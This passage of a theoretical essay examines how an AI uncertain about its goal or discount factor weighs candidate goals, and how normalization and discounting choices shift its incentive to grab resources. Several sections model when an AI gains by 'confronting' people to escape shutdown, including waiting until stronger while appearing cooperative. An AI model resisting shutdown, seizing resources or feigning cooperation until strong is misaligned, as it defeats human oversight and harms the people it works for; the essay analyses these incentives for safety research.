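The numbers that represent a goal have no natural size. Suppose an agent is sure of a goal that gives three outcomes utilities of 0, 6 and 10. It prefers the second outcome to an even chance of the other two, because 6 is more than the expected utility of 5. Multiplying all three utilities by 100 makes the comparison 600 against 500, which doesn't change this choice or any other the agent could face. So no one can tell from its behavior which set of numbers is correct.

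Multiplying does matter once an agent averages over two goals, because larger utilities then have the same effect as a higher credence. If someone multiplies one goal's utilities by 9, an agent with equal credence in both goals will act as if it were 90% sure of that one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* gives the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", which would get far too much weight. (Adding the same number to all of a goal's utilities is harmless, because it raises every plan's average equally.)

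An average over goals is therefore undefined until something fixes their units. This problem didn't arise in the hub example because all three goals were assigned a reward of 1 per step. A rule that fixes the units is called a normalization, and most work on these rules concerns people who are unsure which moral theory is right.

### A modest plan and a grab for resources

Suppose an AI has two candidate goals. One is satiable, so a small amount of resources is enough to achieve it. The other is linear in resources, so having twice as much is always worth twice as much. The AI can follow a modest plan or grab all the resources it can:

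| Candidate goal | Credence | Modest plan | Grab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable | 99% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Linear | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |

If the AI averages these numbers as they stand, the modest plan is worth 1 and the grab is worth 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 10.89. It therefore grabs the resources, even though it is 99% sure that the modest plan serves its goal better. It would do the same at any credence in the linear goal above about 0.01%.

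The grab wins in raw units only because of how someone chose to write the linear goal. If that goal counted its output in millions, it would value the two plans at 0.000001 and 0.001. The modest plan would then win, scoring about 0.99 to the grab's 0.89.

The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed equal-range normalization, which treats the best available option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad. Under the satiable goal, the modest plan now scores 1 and the grab 0, and under the linear goal the scores are reversed. The modest plan wins, with an expected score of 0.99 to the grab's 0.01. With only two plans, any rule that gives each goal's scores the same spread has the same result, because the AI then picks whichever plan is best under the goal it considers more likely.

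With three or more plans, the answer depends on which plans count. Suppose the AI could also do nothing, which is worth 0 under both goals, or cause a disaster, which is worth −99 under the satiable goal and 1 under the linear one. A vast grab would be worth 0.9 under the satiable goal and 1,000,000 under the linear one, but it is beyond the AI's abilities.

| Plans that count toward the range | Modest plan | Grab |
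|---|---|---|
| Only these two | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| These two and doing nothing | 0.990 | 0.901 |
| These two and the disaster | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| These two, the disaster and the vast grab | 0.990 | 0.989 |

Counting the disaster changes the decision even though neither goal favors the disaster. It stretches the satiable goal's range from 0.1 to 100, so the difference of 0.1 between the modest plan and the grab almost disappears. Counting the vast grab stretches the linear goal's range in the same way and reverses the decision again.

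### Equal range or equal variance

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reject equal range because it depends only on the best and worst options. In their example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. Her other 1% is in a theory that divides nearly all acts into permitted and forbidden, and forbids lying. Equal range makes one lie as bad as 10 billion lives of agony, so it implies that she shouldn't lie, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

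One proposal is to give every goal the same variance, the average squared distance of its values from their mean. Suppose one goal gives half of 1,000 plans a value of 0 and the other half a value of 1. A second goal gives one plan 0, one plan 1 and all the rest 0.5. Both goals have the same range, but the first has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) about 22 times as large. Equalizing the variances therefore multiplies the second goal's values by about 22 relative to the first's.

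The aim is to give theories held with equal credence an "equal say" in decisions. A theory that values all options equally has no influence, so one measure of a theory's influence is how far its values are from uniform. This distance is the standard deviation, so theories have equal influence when their values are scaled to have equal variance. Another measure is how much a tiny increase in credence in a theory would improve the decision by that theory's own standards. This also leads to equal variance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that other rules, including equal range, follow from different assumptions about influence. Of the rules they consider, only equal variance can be derived in both ways.

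Variance also has a weakness, because it changes when someone splits one option into two identical ones. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting the last option raises one variance to 59.2 and the other to 66.2, so the theories need rescaling even though nothing morally important has changed. They solve this by assigning each option a size and dividing that size when the option is split. But someone has to choose the sizes, which is much like deciding how many states there are in Thorstad's Dreamland.

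A further choice is whether to normalize over the options available in the present decision or over all the options an agent might ever face. The first method is easier to use, but it can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A. It also can't represent a decision as mattering more under one theory than another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the second method for these reasons, while *Moral Uncertainty*, which two of them co-wrote, tentatively prefers the first.

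The choice is especially awkward for an agent that is gaining power, because power gives it more plans to choose from. If the AI above normalizes by equal range over the plans it can currently carry out, it will switch from the modest plan to the grab once it becomes able to cause the disaster. This can happen even if it has learned nothing about its goal and has no wish to cause the disaster. Normalizing over every plan it might ever face would prevent the switch, but its decision would then depend on plans it may never be able to carry out, such as the vast grab.

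### An AI unsure of its own utility function

Armstrong applies the same ideas to an AI that is unsure which utility function is its own. In *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, he compares five normalizations by four formal conditions, including that copying a plan should change nothing and that reversing a goal should reverse its normalized version without changing its size. Equal range is crude, but it is the only one of the five that meets all four. Equal variance fails the copying condition, although Armstrong notes that this matters less if plans have sizes.

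Another of the five scales the goals so that the gap in value between the best plan and the average plan is the same for each. Armstrong points out that this gap is how much an agent would gain by learning its goal, if it knew nothing about the goal and would otherwise choose a plan at random. For a robot on its way to the hub, the gap is 5.4 under each goal, so the message is worth 5.4 to it.

Equalizing this gap makes every goal equally worth discovering, but it fails the condition about reversal. If a goal gave one outcome −8.1 instead of 8.1 and still gave the others 0, the gap would be only 2.7. The rule would therefore double that goal's numbers relative to those of its opposite, so avoiding a single outcome would count twice as much as reaching it.

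### Domination by a high-stakes goal

Equal say is attractive because without it, a goal with a tiny credence can control nearly every decision. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe someone who has 99.9999% credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001% in a theory that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving $10^{100}$ lives. If both theories place the same value on a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

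The linear goal dominates the AI's decision in the same way. Large amounts of power tend to score very high on goals that always benefit from more resources, but not on satiable goals. If designers give an AI many candidate goals and average them in raw units, one resource-hungry candidate could be enough to make it seek resources. The satiable candidates do little to offset this if, as in the example, the grab lowers their scores by only 0.1.

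Designers could limit this by putting an upper bound on each goal's utilities. If the linear goal could never be worth more than 10, the grab would be worth 0.991 and the modest plan 1, so the AI would choose the modest plan. But a bound of 11 would reverse that choice, and neither bound has any meaning until the goals share a scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, bounded utilities can also make an agent extremely averse to risk near the upper bound and eager for risk near the lower one.

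Infinite stakes would be a worse problem, because an action has no defined average value if an agent gives some credence to a goal on which it is infinitely good and some to a goal on which it is infinitely bad. MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary uncertainty about the world raises the same problem, for instance if there is some chance of an infinitely good afterlife. They expect one solution to work for both. This seems right, but an agent unsure of its goal then needs that solution too, and they don't think anyone has found a wholly satisfactory one.

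### When the scale doesn't matter

The agent doesn't need a common scale if one plan is best under every candidate goal, even if the goals rank the other plans differently. In the example, if the grab were worth 1.1 instead of 0.9 under the satiable goal, it would be the better plan under both goals, and the AI would choose it whatever positive numbers multiplied them. Similarly, a delivery robot that has to charge its battery to reach any of its possible addresses will charge it on any scale.

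The original off-switch game also has this property, because the human in it is always right. A human who makes mistakes may stop an action that is valuable under one candidate goal and allow an action that is harmful under another. The robot's choice can then depend on the scale.

When the candidate goals disagree, the choice of scale doesn't always change the decision. A robot with equal credence in goals A, B and C does better to go to the hub if it expects a message there, although goal A alone would favor entering A directly. Multiplying A's rewards would change the robot's decision only if the factor were more than 18. So with equal credences, the hub remains the better choice despite fairly large errors of scale, although the scales of patient and impatient goals can differ by more than a factor of 18.

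### What could fix the scale for an AI

MacAskill and colleagues use equal variance only as a fallback for theories that really can't be compared. They argue that many theories can be. For example, one form of utilitarianism counts only humans, while another also counts other animals, at half the value of a human. The natural comparison gives a human life the same value under both:

| World | Humans only | Humans and animals |
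|---|---|---|
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

If an empty world is worth 0 and these are the only possible worlds, giving both theories the same range would reduce the second theory's 500 to 100 and its 100 to 20. Human lives would then be worth a fifth as much under that theory, just because it also values something else. Equalizing the variance would have a similar effect. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, also looks for classes of theories that share enough principles to support a comparison.

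Some of an AI's candidate goals could share a scale because they value some outcome equally. Suppose a cleaning robot isn't sure whether its instructions cover only the house or the garden too. Both readings could give a clean kitchen the same value, so the second would have more at stake because it also values the garden. But two goals could match in different places, and saying that they share a scale doesn't settle which match is right. The satiable and linear goals could give the same value to the first unit of resources, in which case the raw numbers may be right and the AI should grab. Or they could give the same value to going from the worst plan to the best, which amounts to giving them equal ranges.

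The philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed that a person could avoid comparing theories by dividing their credence among hypotheses about how valuable each option is. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, agrees that this works once all the hypotheses use the same unit, but argues that finding that unit may raise the original problem of comparison again. Suppose someone is unsure whether to eat fish and finds one formula for the value of the options on a blog by Peter Singer and another in an old manuscript by W. D. Ross. Even without any theories to compare, they still have no way to convert one formula's units into the other's.

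Aboodi thinks a person can put rival goals on one scale by building all the hypotheses themselves. In one example, Inti has conflicting intuitions about animal suffering and is deciding whether to eat a fish. If animal suffering is negligible, she values eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. If it matters as much as human suffering, she values eating the fish at −6. Avoiding it stays at −1 because the disappointment of going without is equally bad under both hypotheses, and this gives her a common unit for comparing them. With equal credence in the two hypotheses, eating averages −2.5 and avoiding averages −1, so she doesn't eat the fish.

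An AI's designers might express all its candidate goals in one unit, as in Arbital's cake example, where both answers are amounts in euros. The AI would then have everything it needs for its calculation, but the designers would have decided how much each goal counts and may have decided badly. If the candidate goals came from separate reward models or from different people's instructions, the AI would be more like the person with the blog and the manuscript. Evidence about which goal is right would change only the AI's credences and wouldn't provide an exchange rate between the goals.

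### If nothing fixes the scale

Some designs rank goals instead of averaging them. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), a planner ranks moral theories by priority and considers a lower-ranked theory only when those above it don't settle the choice. Theories of equal rank need some other method. An AI that ranked the satiable goal first would always choose the modest plan, however much it lost under the linear goal. If it ranked the linear goal first, it would grab resources even though it gave that goal a credence of only 1%. Ranking removes the need for a common unit, but it discards information about how likely each goal is and how much is at stake.

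*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses agents with a strictly ordered list of reward functions, in which the relative importance of their values never changes. It suggests putting the agent's own achievement last, so that the agent would choose the best policy for its task from among the moral ones. This could restrain an AI's pursuit of power if the higher-ranked values ruled out harmful ways of gaining it, but only because the designers had chosen that order.

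Another approach lets the candidate goals vote. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* tests a system in which each goal, called a theory, has an equal budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. The effect of those votes is multiplied by the agent's credence in the theory. The scale of a theory's values doesn't affect its budget. But a theory may spend all its votes on an option it only slightly prefers, so a good compromise that is no theory's first choice can't win. Raising the stakes for one theory also doesn't increase its influence. The paper raises the possibility, which it didn't test, that a theory could gain by creating high-stakes situations that make its rivals use up their votes.

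A less drastic response is to keep expected utility but accept that it sometimes gives no answer. For theories whose own values are partly incomparable, MacAskill and colleagues suggest calling one option better only if it has the higher expected value on every acceptable way of filling in the missing comparisons. One can extend this to the missing scale. Let $k$ be the number by which the AI should multiply the linear goal's utilities. The grab then has the higher average if

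$$0.01 \times 999\,k \;>\; 0.99 \times 0.1, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad k > 0.0099$$

The AI should grab if all acceptable values of $k$ are above this threshold, and choose the modest plan if all are below it. If some are above it and some are below, neither plan is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three views about what to do when probabilities are indeterminate, and they also apply when the scale is indeterminate. On one view, what the agent should do is indeterminate too. On a more permissive view, the agent may choose any plan that is best on at least one acceptable scale, so the AI would be free to grab power or not. A third kind of view gives a definite answer by making the agent averse to the indeterminacy. For example, the agent might judge each plan by its lowest average on any acceptable scale.

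Whether the third view makes the AI cautious about power depends on where the linear goal's zero is. If $k$ could be anything from 0.001 to 1, the modest plan's lowest average is 0.99 and the grab's is 0.90, so the AI would choose the modest plan. Subtracting 1,000 from both of the linear goal's utilities doesn't change what that goal favors, but it makes the modest plan worth −999 under that goal and the grab 0. The modest plan's lowest average then falls to −9 and the grab's to 0.89, so the AI would choose the grab under the same rule.

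## Uncertainty about how much the future counts

Two candidate goals can value the same states but discount future rewards differently. An endless stream of equal rewards is worth 50 times as much under a goal with a discount factor of 0.99 as under one with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent that gives some credence to both has to decide how patient to be. That decision affects how much it wants power, because the benefits of power usually take time to arrive.

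### How patience affects the pull toward power

The theorem of Turner and colleagues about keeping options open holds for every discount factor, but it is weakest for an agent that cares only about its next reward. In the corridor, such an agent compares only the rewards in rooms L and R, so it doesn't matter that R leads on to S. If the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, each door is equally likely to be the better one. With rewards of 5, 3 and 1, each door is better in three of the six permutations when the discount factor is below 0.5. Above 0.5, the right door is better in four of the six, because an agent with rewards of 3 in L, 1 in R and 5 in S now does better to pass through R to reach S.

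Patience also affects which differences in power matter. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 for a discount factor of 0.99. A very patient agent therefore loses little power by making a move it can quickly reverse, but loses a lot from a change it can't, such as being shut down.

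Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how patient an AI must be before it gains by removing human control. The AI collects a reward of 1 at every step while it is running. At each step, people shut it down permanently with probability $p$. The AI can instead confront them, which always succeeds and ends the risk of shutdown. Confrontation uses up that step's reward and a further amount $C$. The AI's gain from confronting people at once, compared with never doing so, is

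$$\Delta = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - C - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

The last term is the reward the AI expects if it cooperates. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma(1-p)$, because the AI values later rewards less and may not still be running to collect them.

If $C$ is 0, the AI gains from confrontation when its discount factor is above $1/(1+\sqrt p)$. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, this threshold is about 0.91. The threshold never falls below 0.5, so an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 or less has nothing to gain, however likely people are to shut it down. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown per step, the AI would accept a $C$ of up to 3.7. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance, it would accept a $C$ of up to 48.75.

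Saklakov also argues that people who expect an AI to gain from confrontation will try to shut it down first. The threat of shutdown could make confrontation attractive to less patient systems too. Raising the chance of shutdown from 1% to 25% per step lowers the patience threshold for confrontation from 0.91 to 0.67.

The paper cites the power-seeking theorems for the claim that almost every reward function favors avoiding shutdown, which is more than they prove. But the thresholds don't depend on this claim, because the model assumes that the AI gets a reward while it is running and nothing afterward.

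### Averaging a patient goal with an impatient one

Economists have studied a similar problem because the value they put on the distant future depends heavily on the discount rate. Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that a cost that arises in 100 years counts more than 54 times as much at a rate of 2% a year as at 6%. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued for averaging the discount factors, not the rates, when no one knows which rate will be right. If 2% and 6% are equally likely, the average rate is 4%, but averaging the factors for a delay of 100 years gives the same result as a single rate of about 2.7%.

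The same reasoning applies to an agent that is unsure of its own discount factor, if a reward now counts equally under all its candidate goals. Suppose its credence in discount factor $\gamma_i$ is $p_i$. A reward of 1 at step $t$ is then worth

$$A(t) = \sum_i p_i\,\gamma_i^{\,t}$$

to it now. The effective discount factor per step is $A(t)^{1/t}$, the single factor that would have the same result over that delay. With 0.5 and 0.99 equally likely, it rises as the delay gets longer:

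| Delay in steps | Worth of 1 if the factor is 0.5 | Worth of 1 if the factor is 0.99 | Average | Effective factor per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.745 | 0.745 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.904 | 0.453 | 0.924 |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.366 | 0.183 | 0.983 |

To see where this leads, let $\gamma_m$ be the largest of the possible factors and $p_m$ the agent's credence in it. Then

$$A(t)^{1/t} = \gamma_m\Big[\,p_m + \sum_{i\neq m} p_i\Big(\frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_m}\Big)^{t}\,\Big]^{1/t}$$

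The bracket lies between $p_m$ and 1, so its $t$-th root approaches 1 as $t$ grows. The effective factor therefore approaches $\gamma_m$, which is 0.99 in the example. A larger discount factor means a lower discount rate, so this is Weitzman's result that the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate.

The size of $p_m$ affects how soon this happens, but not whether it does. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that its discount factor is 0.5 and gives a 1% chance to 0.99. The patient goal then contributes more than half of the value the agent places on any reward at step 7 or later.

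The result is more extreme if there is no largest factor. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, show that averaging $\gamma^t$ evenly over all discount factors from 0 up to 1 gives $1/(1+t)$. This is an example of hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. If an agent spread its credence evenly over these factors, a reward of 1 at every step would be worth $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ to it. This sum grows without limit, even though the total is finite under each candidate goal.

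Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, obtains a similar infinity from weaker assumptions about patience. He supposes that the rate at which we should discount future people's well-being is uncertain, and that rates near zero are possible but very improbable. In a model where global warming could be extremely severe, the expected discounted harm is then infinite. Weitzman admits that he "reverse engineered" the example. He adds that ignoring everything after, say, 200 years removes the infinity, but that the answer then depends on the cutoff. Designers who gave an AI a wide range of possible discount factors would face the same difficulty, because its long-term plans would depend mainly on the most patient goal they included.

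### What the agent would give up for later gains

Acquiring resources usually means giving something up now for a larger benefit later. Suppose an agent can give up a reward of 1 now to get a reward of $X$ at step 20. If it were sure of the patient goal, it would do this for any $X$ above about 1.2, whereas if it were sure of the impatient goal, $X$ would have to exceed about a million. With equal credence in both, it averages the two goals' discount factors for step 20. The average is about 0.41, or half of $0.99^{20}$, because the impatient goal adds almost nothing, so the agent makes the trade for any $X$ above about 2.4. Even with only 1% credence in the patient goal, it would make the trade for any $X$ above about 122.

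So an agent that is unsure how much the future counts will make most of the long-term investments that a patient agent would. This increases the pull toward power, but the result depends on how the two goals are put on a common scale. In the calculation, a reward now is equally valuable under both goals, so the patient goal places far more value on the future as a whole. One could instead rescale each goal's weights to add up to the same total over all steps, multiplying the patient goal's weights, which add up to 100, by 0.01, and the impatient goal's, which add up to 2, by 0.5. Giving up 1 now then loses an average of 0.255, while each unit at step 20 is worth only about 0.0041, so $X$ must exceed about 62.

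The scale matters just as much in the confrontation model. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step and a $C$ of 0, the agent gains 48.75 from confrontation under the patient goal and loses 0.98 under the impatient one. If a reward now counts equally under both goals, the agent gains on average from confrontation whenever its credence in the patient goal is above about 2%. If the two goals have equal totals instead, the threshold is just over 50%.

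If both goals are interpretations of one instruction, such as to make paperclips, it seems natural to count a paperclip made today equally under both. But this doesn't give the two goals equal influence on the agent's choices.

### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

The economist Christian Gollier showed that a method that looks just as reasonable as Weitzman's leads to the opposite result. It converts the present sacrifice into future value and averages that, whereas Weitzman's method converts future benefits into present value and averages those. In the example, 1 now is equivalent to about 1.2 at step 20 under the patient goal and about 1,050,000 under the impatient one. The average is about 524,000, so $X$ would have to exceed that. As the delay grows, the effective discount factor under Gollier's method approaches 0.5, the lowest possible one.

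For an agent unsure of its goal, these are two more ways of choosing a scale:

| What counts equally under both goals | What $X$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| A reward now | 2.4 |
| The same reward at every step forever | 62 |
| A reward at step 20 | 524,000 |

*How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2009) resolves the puzzle for investors. In the model, the uncertain rate is the return on capital, and people choose how much to consume at each date once they know it. A person who has planned well is then indifferent between consuming a little more now and investing that amount to consume the proceeds later. The model weights each possible rate by its probability and by how much a little extra consumption would be worth at that rate. Consumption now and consumption later need different weights, and with the right weights both methods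 give the same answer. The effective rate still falls toward the lowest possible one. Weitzman's original rule is exactly right if utility is the logarithm of consumption, because people then consume the same amount at first whatever the rate is.

The weights remove the disagreement in the example. Suppose a reward now counts equally under both goals, so that each has a weight of one half in the present. A reward at step 20 is worth about 860,000 times as much under the patient goal as under the impatient one, so the impatient goal should have a weight of about one in 860,000 in a calculation of future value. Multiplying the impatient goal's 1,050,000 by this weight gives about 1.2. The patient goal contributes another 1.2, so the total is 2.4, as before.

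However, this doesn't tell an agent which scale to use. Gollier and Weitzman assume a single utility function, which determines the weights and stays the same whatever the rate of return turns out to be. An agent with several candidate goals has a different utility function for each, so it needs a common scale before it can calculate the weights. Greaves reports that economists widely agree that something like Weitzman's conclusion is correct, but not on why or under exactly which conditions. She also notes that they have hardly examined the case where people are unsure about values rather than facts. Another paper by Weitzman averaged the opinions of 2,160 economists about the right discount rate without separating their views on values from their views on facts.

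The long-run result is more robust than the figure for any one delay. If the agent uses the same scale for all its decisions, the most patient goal eventually dominates, whatever the scale. With equal totals, the effective factor per step is about 0.952 over 100 steps and 0.986 over 1,000, so it still approaches 0.99, but more slowly. Gollier's method avoids this only by changing the scale for every delay, which nearly doubles the importance of the impatient goal relative to the patient one with each extra step.

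### Plans that the agent doesn't carry out

An agent that averages discount factors may make plans that it later abandons. Suppose it gives equal credence to discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5, and can have a reward of 1 at step 10 or 1.2 at step 11. At the start, it values the first at 0.45 and the second at 0.54, so it plans to wait. If it applies the same credences again at step 10, it values the immediate reward at 1 and the later one at 1.2 times 0.745, or 0.89, so it takes the 1. An agent that was sure of either discount factor would keep to its plan, which would be to wait if the factor was 0.99 and to take the 1 if it was 0.5.

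An agent that is unsure how much the future counts could keep putting off sacrifices and so never accumulate anything. Suppose that at any step it can give up 1 unit of value to get 2 units twenty steps later. It won't do this now, because it currently values the later 2 units at only 0.82. But it would like to do it at the next step, because it currently values that sacrifice at 0.745 and the resulting gain at 0.81. When the next step comes, it faces the same choice and puts it off again.

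An agent that foresees this has a reason to commit itself in advance. It would give up as much as 0.29 now to ensure that it makes the investment at step 10. Greaves notes that declining discount rates of Weitzman's kind raise the question of what to do when one expects one's later self to reverse a decision. An AI might respond by restricting its own future choices or by building another system to carry out the plan, and either would give it more control over what happens later.

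The agent is inconsistent because it starts discounting afresh at every step. If it keeps discounting from step 0, it carries out its plans. By step 10, the patient goal's weight has fallen to 0.904 and the impatient goal's to about 0.001. The agent then acts as though it were 99.9% sure of the patient goal, although it has learned nothing about which goal is right.

The agent's interest in power can therefore change just because time has passed. In the confrontation model with equal totals, equal credences and a $C$ of 0, the agent loses very slightly by confronting people at step 0. But its best plan is to cooperate for five steps and confront them at step 5, when the impatient goal has little influence left. Saklakov shows that an AI with a single discount factor should confront people either at once or never, but this doesn't hold for an agent that averages two. If the agent started discounting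 afresh at every step, it would always plan to confront people five steps later and never do it.

*Hyperbolic Discounting is Rational* defends discounting of this general shape, arguing that agents unsure of their own future discount rates can rationally discount hyperbolically, which gives the far future much more weight. This argument may justify the values such an agent assigns today. But if the agent will reapply the same credences tomorrow, it still has to account for the choices it will make then.

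### Discounting because of risk

An agent that cares as much about the future as the present may still discount future rewards because it might not survive to collect them. Fedus and colleagues build on an account by Sozou (1998), in which the discount factor is the probability of surviving each step. A discount factor of 0.99 gives every plan the same value as no discounting with a 1% chance of dying at each step. If the agent doesn't know the risk, it averages over the possible risks, and the resulting discounting can be hyperbolic.

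Fedus and colleagues tested this in a simple environment where longer paths led to larger rewards and the agent's risk of dying at each step varied from one attempt to the next. An agent that discounted hyperbolically estimated the value of each path almost exactly, with a mean squared error of 0.002. Agents with a single discount factor had errors of at least 0.566.

Uncertainty about risk doesn't have to make plans inconsistent, because surviving is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of dying is equally likely to be 50% or 1% per step. An agent that has survived ten steps should be about 99.9% sure that the chance is 1%, so it will wait for the 1.2 as planned. The passage of time gives an agent no such evidence about which discount factor its own goal has.

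An agent's reason for discounting matters a great deal for power-seeking, because power can reduce a risk but can't make the agent care more about the future. Two AIs could both discount by 0.5 per step while they cooperate, but for different reasons. The first has a discount factor of 0.5 and faces no risk of shutdown. The second has a discount factor of 0.99 and about a 49.5% chance of shutdown per step, which together also discount the future by about 0.5 per step ($0.99 \times 0.505 \approx 0.5$). Both value cooperation at 2 and would make the same choices between earlier and later rewards. But in Saklakov's model, the first loses 1 by confronting people, while the second gains 97 before subtracting $C$.

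Designers who wanted an AI to plan only for the short term could therefore get very different results depending on how they did it. Giving it a goal with a low discount factor would reduce its interest in power. Shutting it down often would make its expected future equally short, but if it cared about the long term, it would have a strong motive to stop them. If the AI were unsure whether it had a low discount factor or cared about the long term but faced frequent shutdown, a credence of just over 1% in the second possibility would be enough to make confrontation worthwhile with a $C$ of 0, at least if a reward now counted equally under both.

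### Saving or seizing

Patience gives an agent a reason to want resources later, but not necessarily to take them by force. Suppose an agent can either save lawfully or attempt a seizure. Saving yields nothing until step 100, then a reward of 10 at every step. The seizure has a 50% chance of yielding 10 at every step from step 1, and otherwise yields nothing. Saving is better if $\gamma^{99}$ is above one half, which requires a discount factor $\gamma$ above about 0.993. At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent values the seizure at 495 and saving at 366, while at 0.999 it values them at 4,995 and about 9,050.

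If a reward now counts equally under both goals, an agent that considers these two discount factors equally likely will save. As before, the more patient goal has more influence, but here it favors the peaceful option.

This reassurance holds only if the agent expects to keep what it saves. If people might shut it down at any step, and a successful seizure would end that risk, even an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would prefer the seizure once the chance of shutdown exceeded about 0.07% per step. Secure property and a low risk of shutdown would therefore do more than patience alone to make saving attractive.

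A patient agent might also cooperate only until it is stronger. Saklakov notes that the analysis would get more complex if waiting made confrontation more likely to succeed or less costly. Suppose an AI has a discount factor of 0.99, faces a 1% chance of shutdown per step, and would get nothing more after a failed attempt. If its chance of success is 50% and $C$ is 0, confronting people now is worth 49.5, slightly less than the 50.25 from never doing so. But if its chance would rise to 90% after 20 steps, cooperating until then and confronting people afterward is worth about 76. During those 20 steps, it would look the same as an AI that was never going to confront anyone.

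## Whether trained AI systems are agents of this kind

The robots in the examples so far have a list of candidate goals, a credence in each, and a rule for changing the credences. No one writes such a list into a large language model. Developers train it to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and behave in certain ways, and this training produces whatever goals it has. Such a system would be unsure of its goal in the same sense as the robots if there were a fact about what its goal is, it could still get evidence about that fact, and the evidence would change what it pursues. If it instead has several goals with fixed weights, or an indeterminate goal, there is no single goal for it to discover, so it has no reason to keep its options open until it discovers one.

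### Goals that training leaves open

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an experiment in which a tiny neural network learned to find cheese in small mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner, so going for the cheese and going for the corner worked equally well. When the experimenters put the cheese somewhere else, the network went past the cheese to the corner.

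The network's training was consistent with both goals. A value learner of the kind Dewey proposed would have given some credence to each, and would at least have picked up the cheese on its way past. Until it reached the corner, the network acted as if nothing else mattered. So training that leaves a goal open can produce an agent that has settled on one of the possibilities, perhaps not the one its designers wanted, rather than an agent that is unsure of its goal.

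A language model can still be unsure about a particular task. If a user asks it to delete the old files, it may not know which files they mean, and it can ask. A model that mainly wanted to satisfy its user would then resemble the robot in the off-switch game, which averages over the utility functions that the human might have. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize models' estimates of what a person wants. For example, if a model estimates that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also estimate that they would pay $7 to exchange the pen for the mug. Uncertainty about the person doesn't explain the inconsistency, because averaging several consistent sets of prices gives another consistent set.

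### Weighted and if-else compromises

Kokotajlo's forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, and concerns the goals of a fictional system called Agent-3. It distinguishes two ways a system might combine goals. In a weighted compromise, which is the same as plurality, the system pursues both goals in all circumstances and trades them off against each other. In an if-else compromise, it pursues one goal in some circumstances and another in all others.

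Kokotajlo gives the example of a corporation that maximizes profit but would switch to disaster relief if people nearby were begging for help. The corporation doesn't donate some of its profits to relief elsewhere or prepare for a disaster close to home, as it would if it gave disaster relief a fixed weight. An agent that expected to learn whether its goal was profit or relief would also prepare, so that it could act on the answer. Like the corporation, a robot with an if-else compromise between A and B goes straight to A whenever A is the active goal, and doesn't visit the hub to keep B available.

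This doesn't make such a robot safe. If it foresees that its active goal will switch from A to B, it has the reason Bostrom described to prevent the switch, since pursuing B won't advance A. It might then seek power to protect A.

Kokotajlo and two colleagues gave credences of 80%, 90% and 80% that if-else compromises would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals, and 40%, 90% and 80% that weighted compromises would. A system could have both. The forecasters call themselves extremely uncertain, and their figures reflect their own beliefs about the system, not the system's beliefs about itself.

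Kokotajlo also suggests that an AI's goals may be stable only in familiar circumstances. Two friends who say they have the same values can disagree sharply about a strange thought experiment, and either might have answered differently after watching a different film the day before. An AI in a situation unlike its training might extend its goals just as accidentally, which would make them nearly indeterminate. The AI could still value time to reflect if it trusted whatever conclusion it would reach, as Skyrms's version of Good's theorem allows. But it would have little reason to trust a conclusion that depended on such accidents.

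An agent that is certain how much weight it gives each of its goals can still be restrained by those weights. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad points out that staying switched on may help an agent achieve one of its goals and still conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. Suppose resisting shutdown is worth 1 to an agent's task but −3 to its goal of respecting people. The agent resists only if respect has less than a quarter of the total weight. So even if we know that survival serves one of an agent's goals, we can't predict what it will do without knowing what else it values and how much.

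In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith describes an agent that wants to spend the next week with its family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let it check the paperclip repeatedly, but would require a month away from home. The agent would probably stay home and accept being slightly less sure that it had made the paperclip. Carlsmith notes that this could change if the agent were powerful enough to take over without leaving its family.

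### Clean and messy goals

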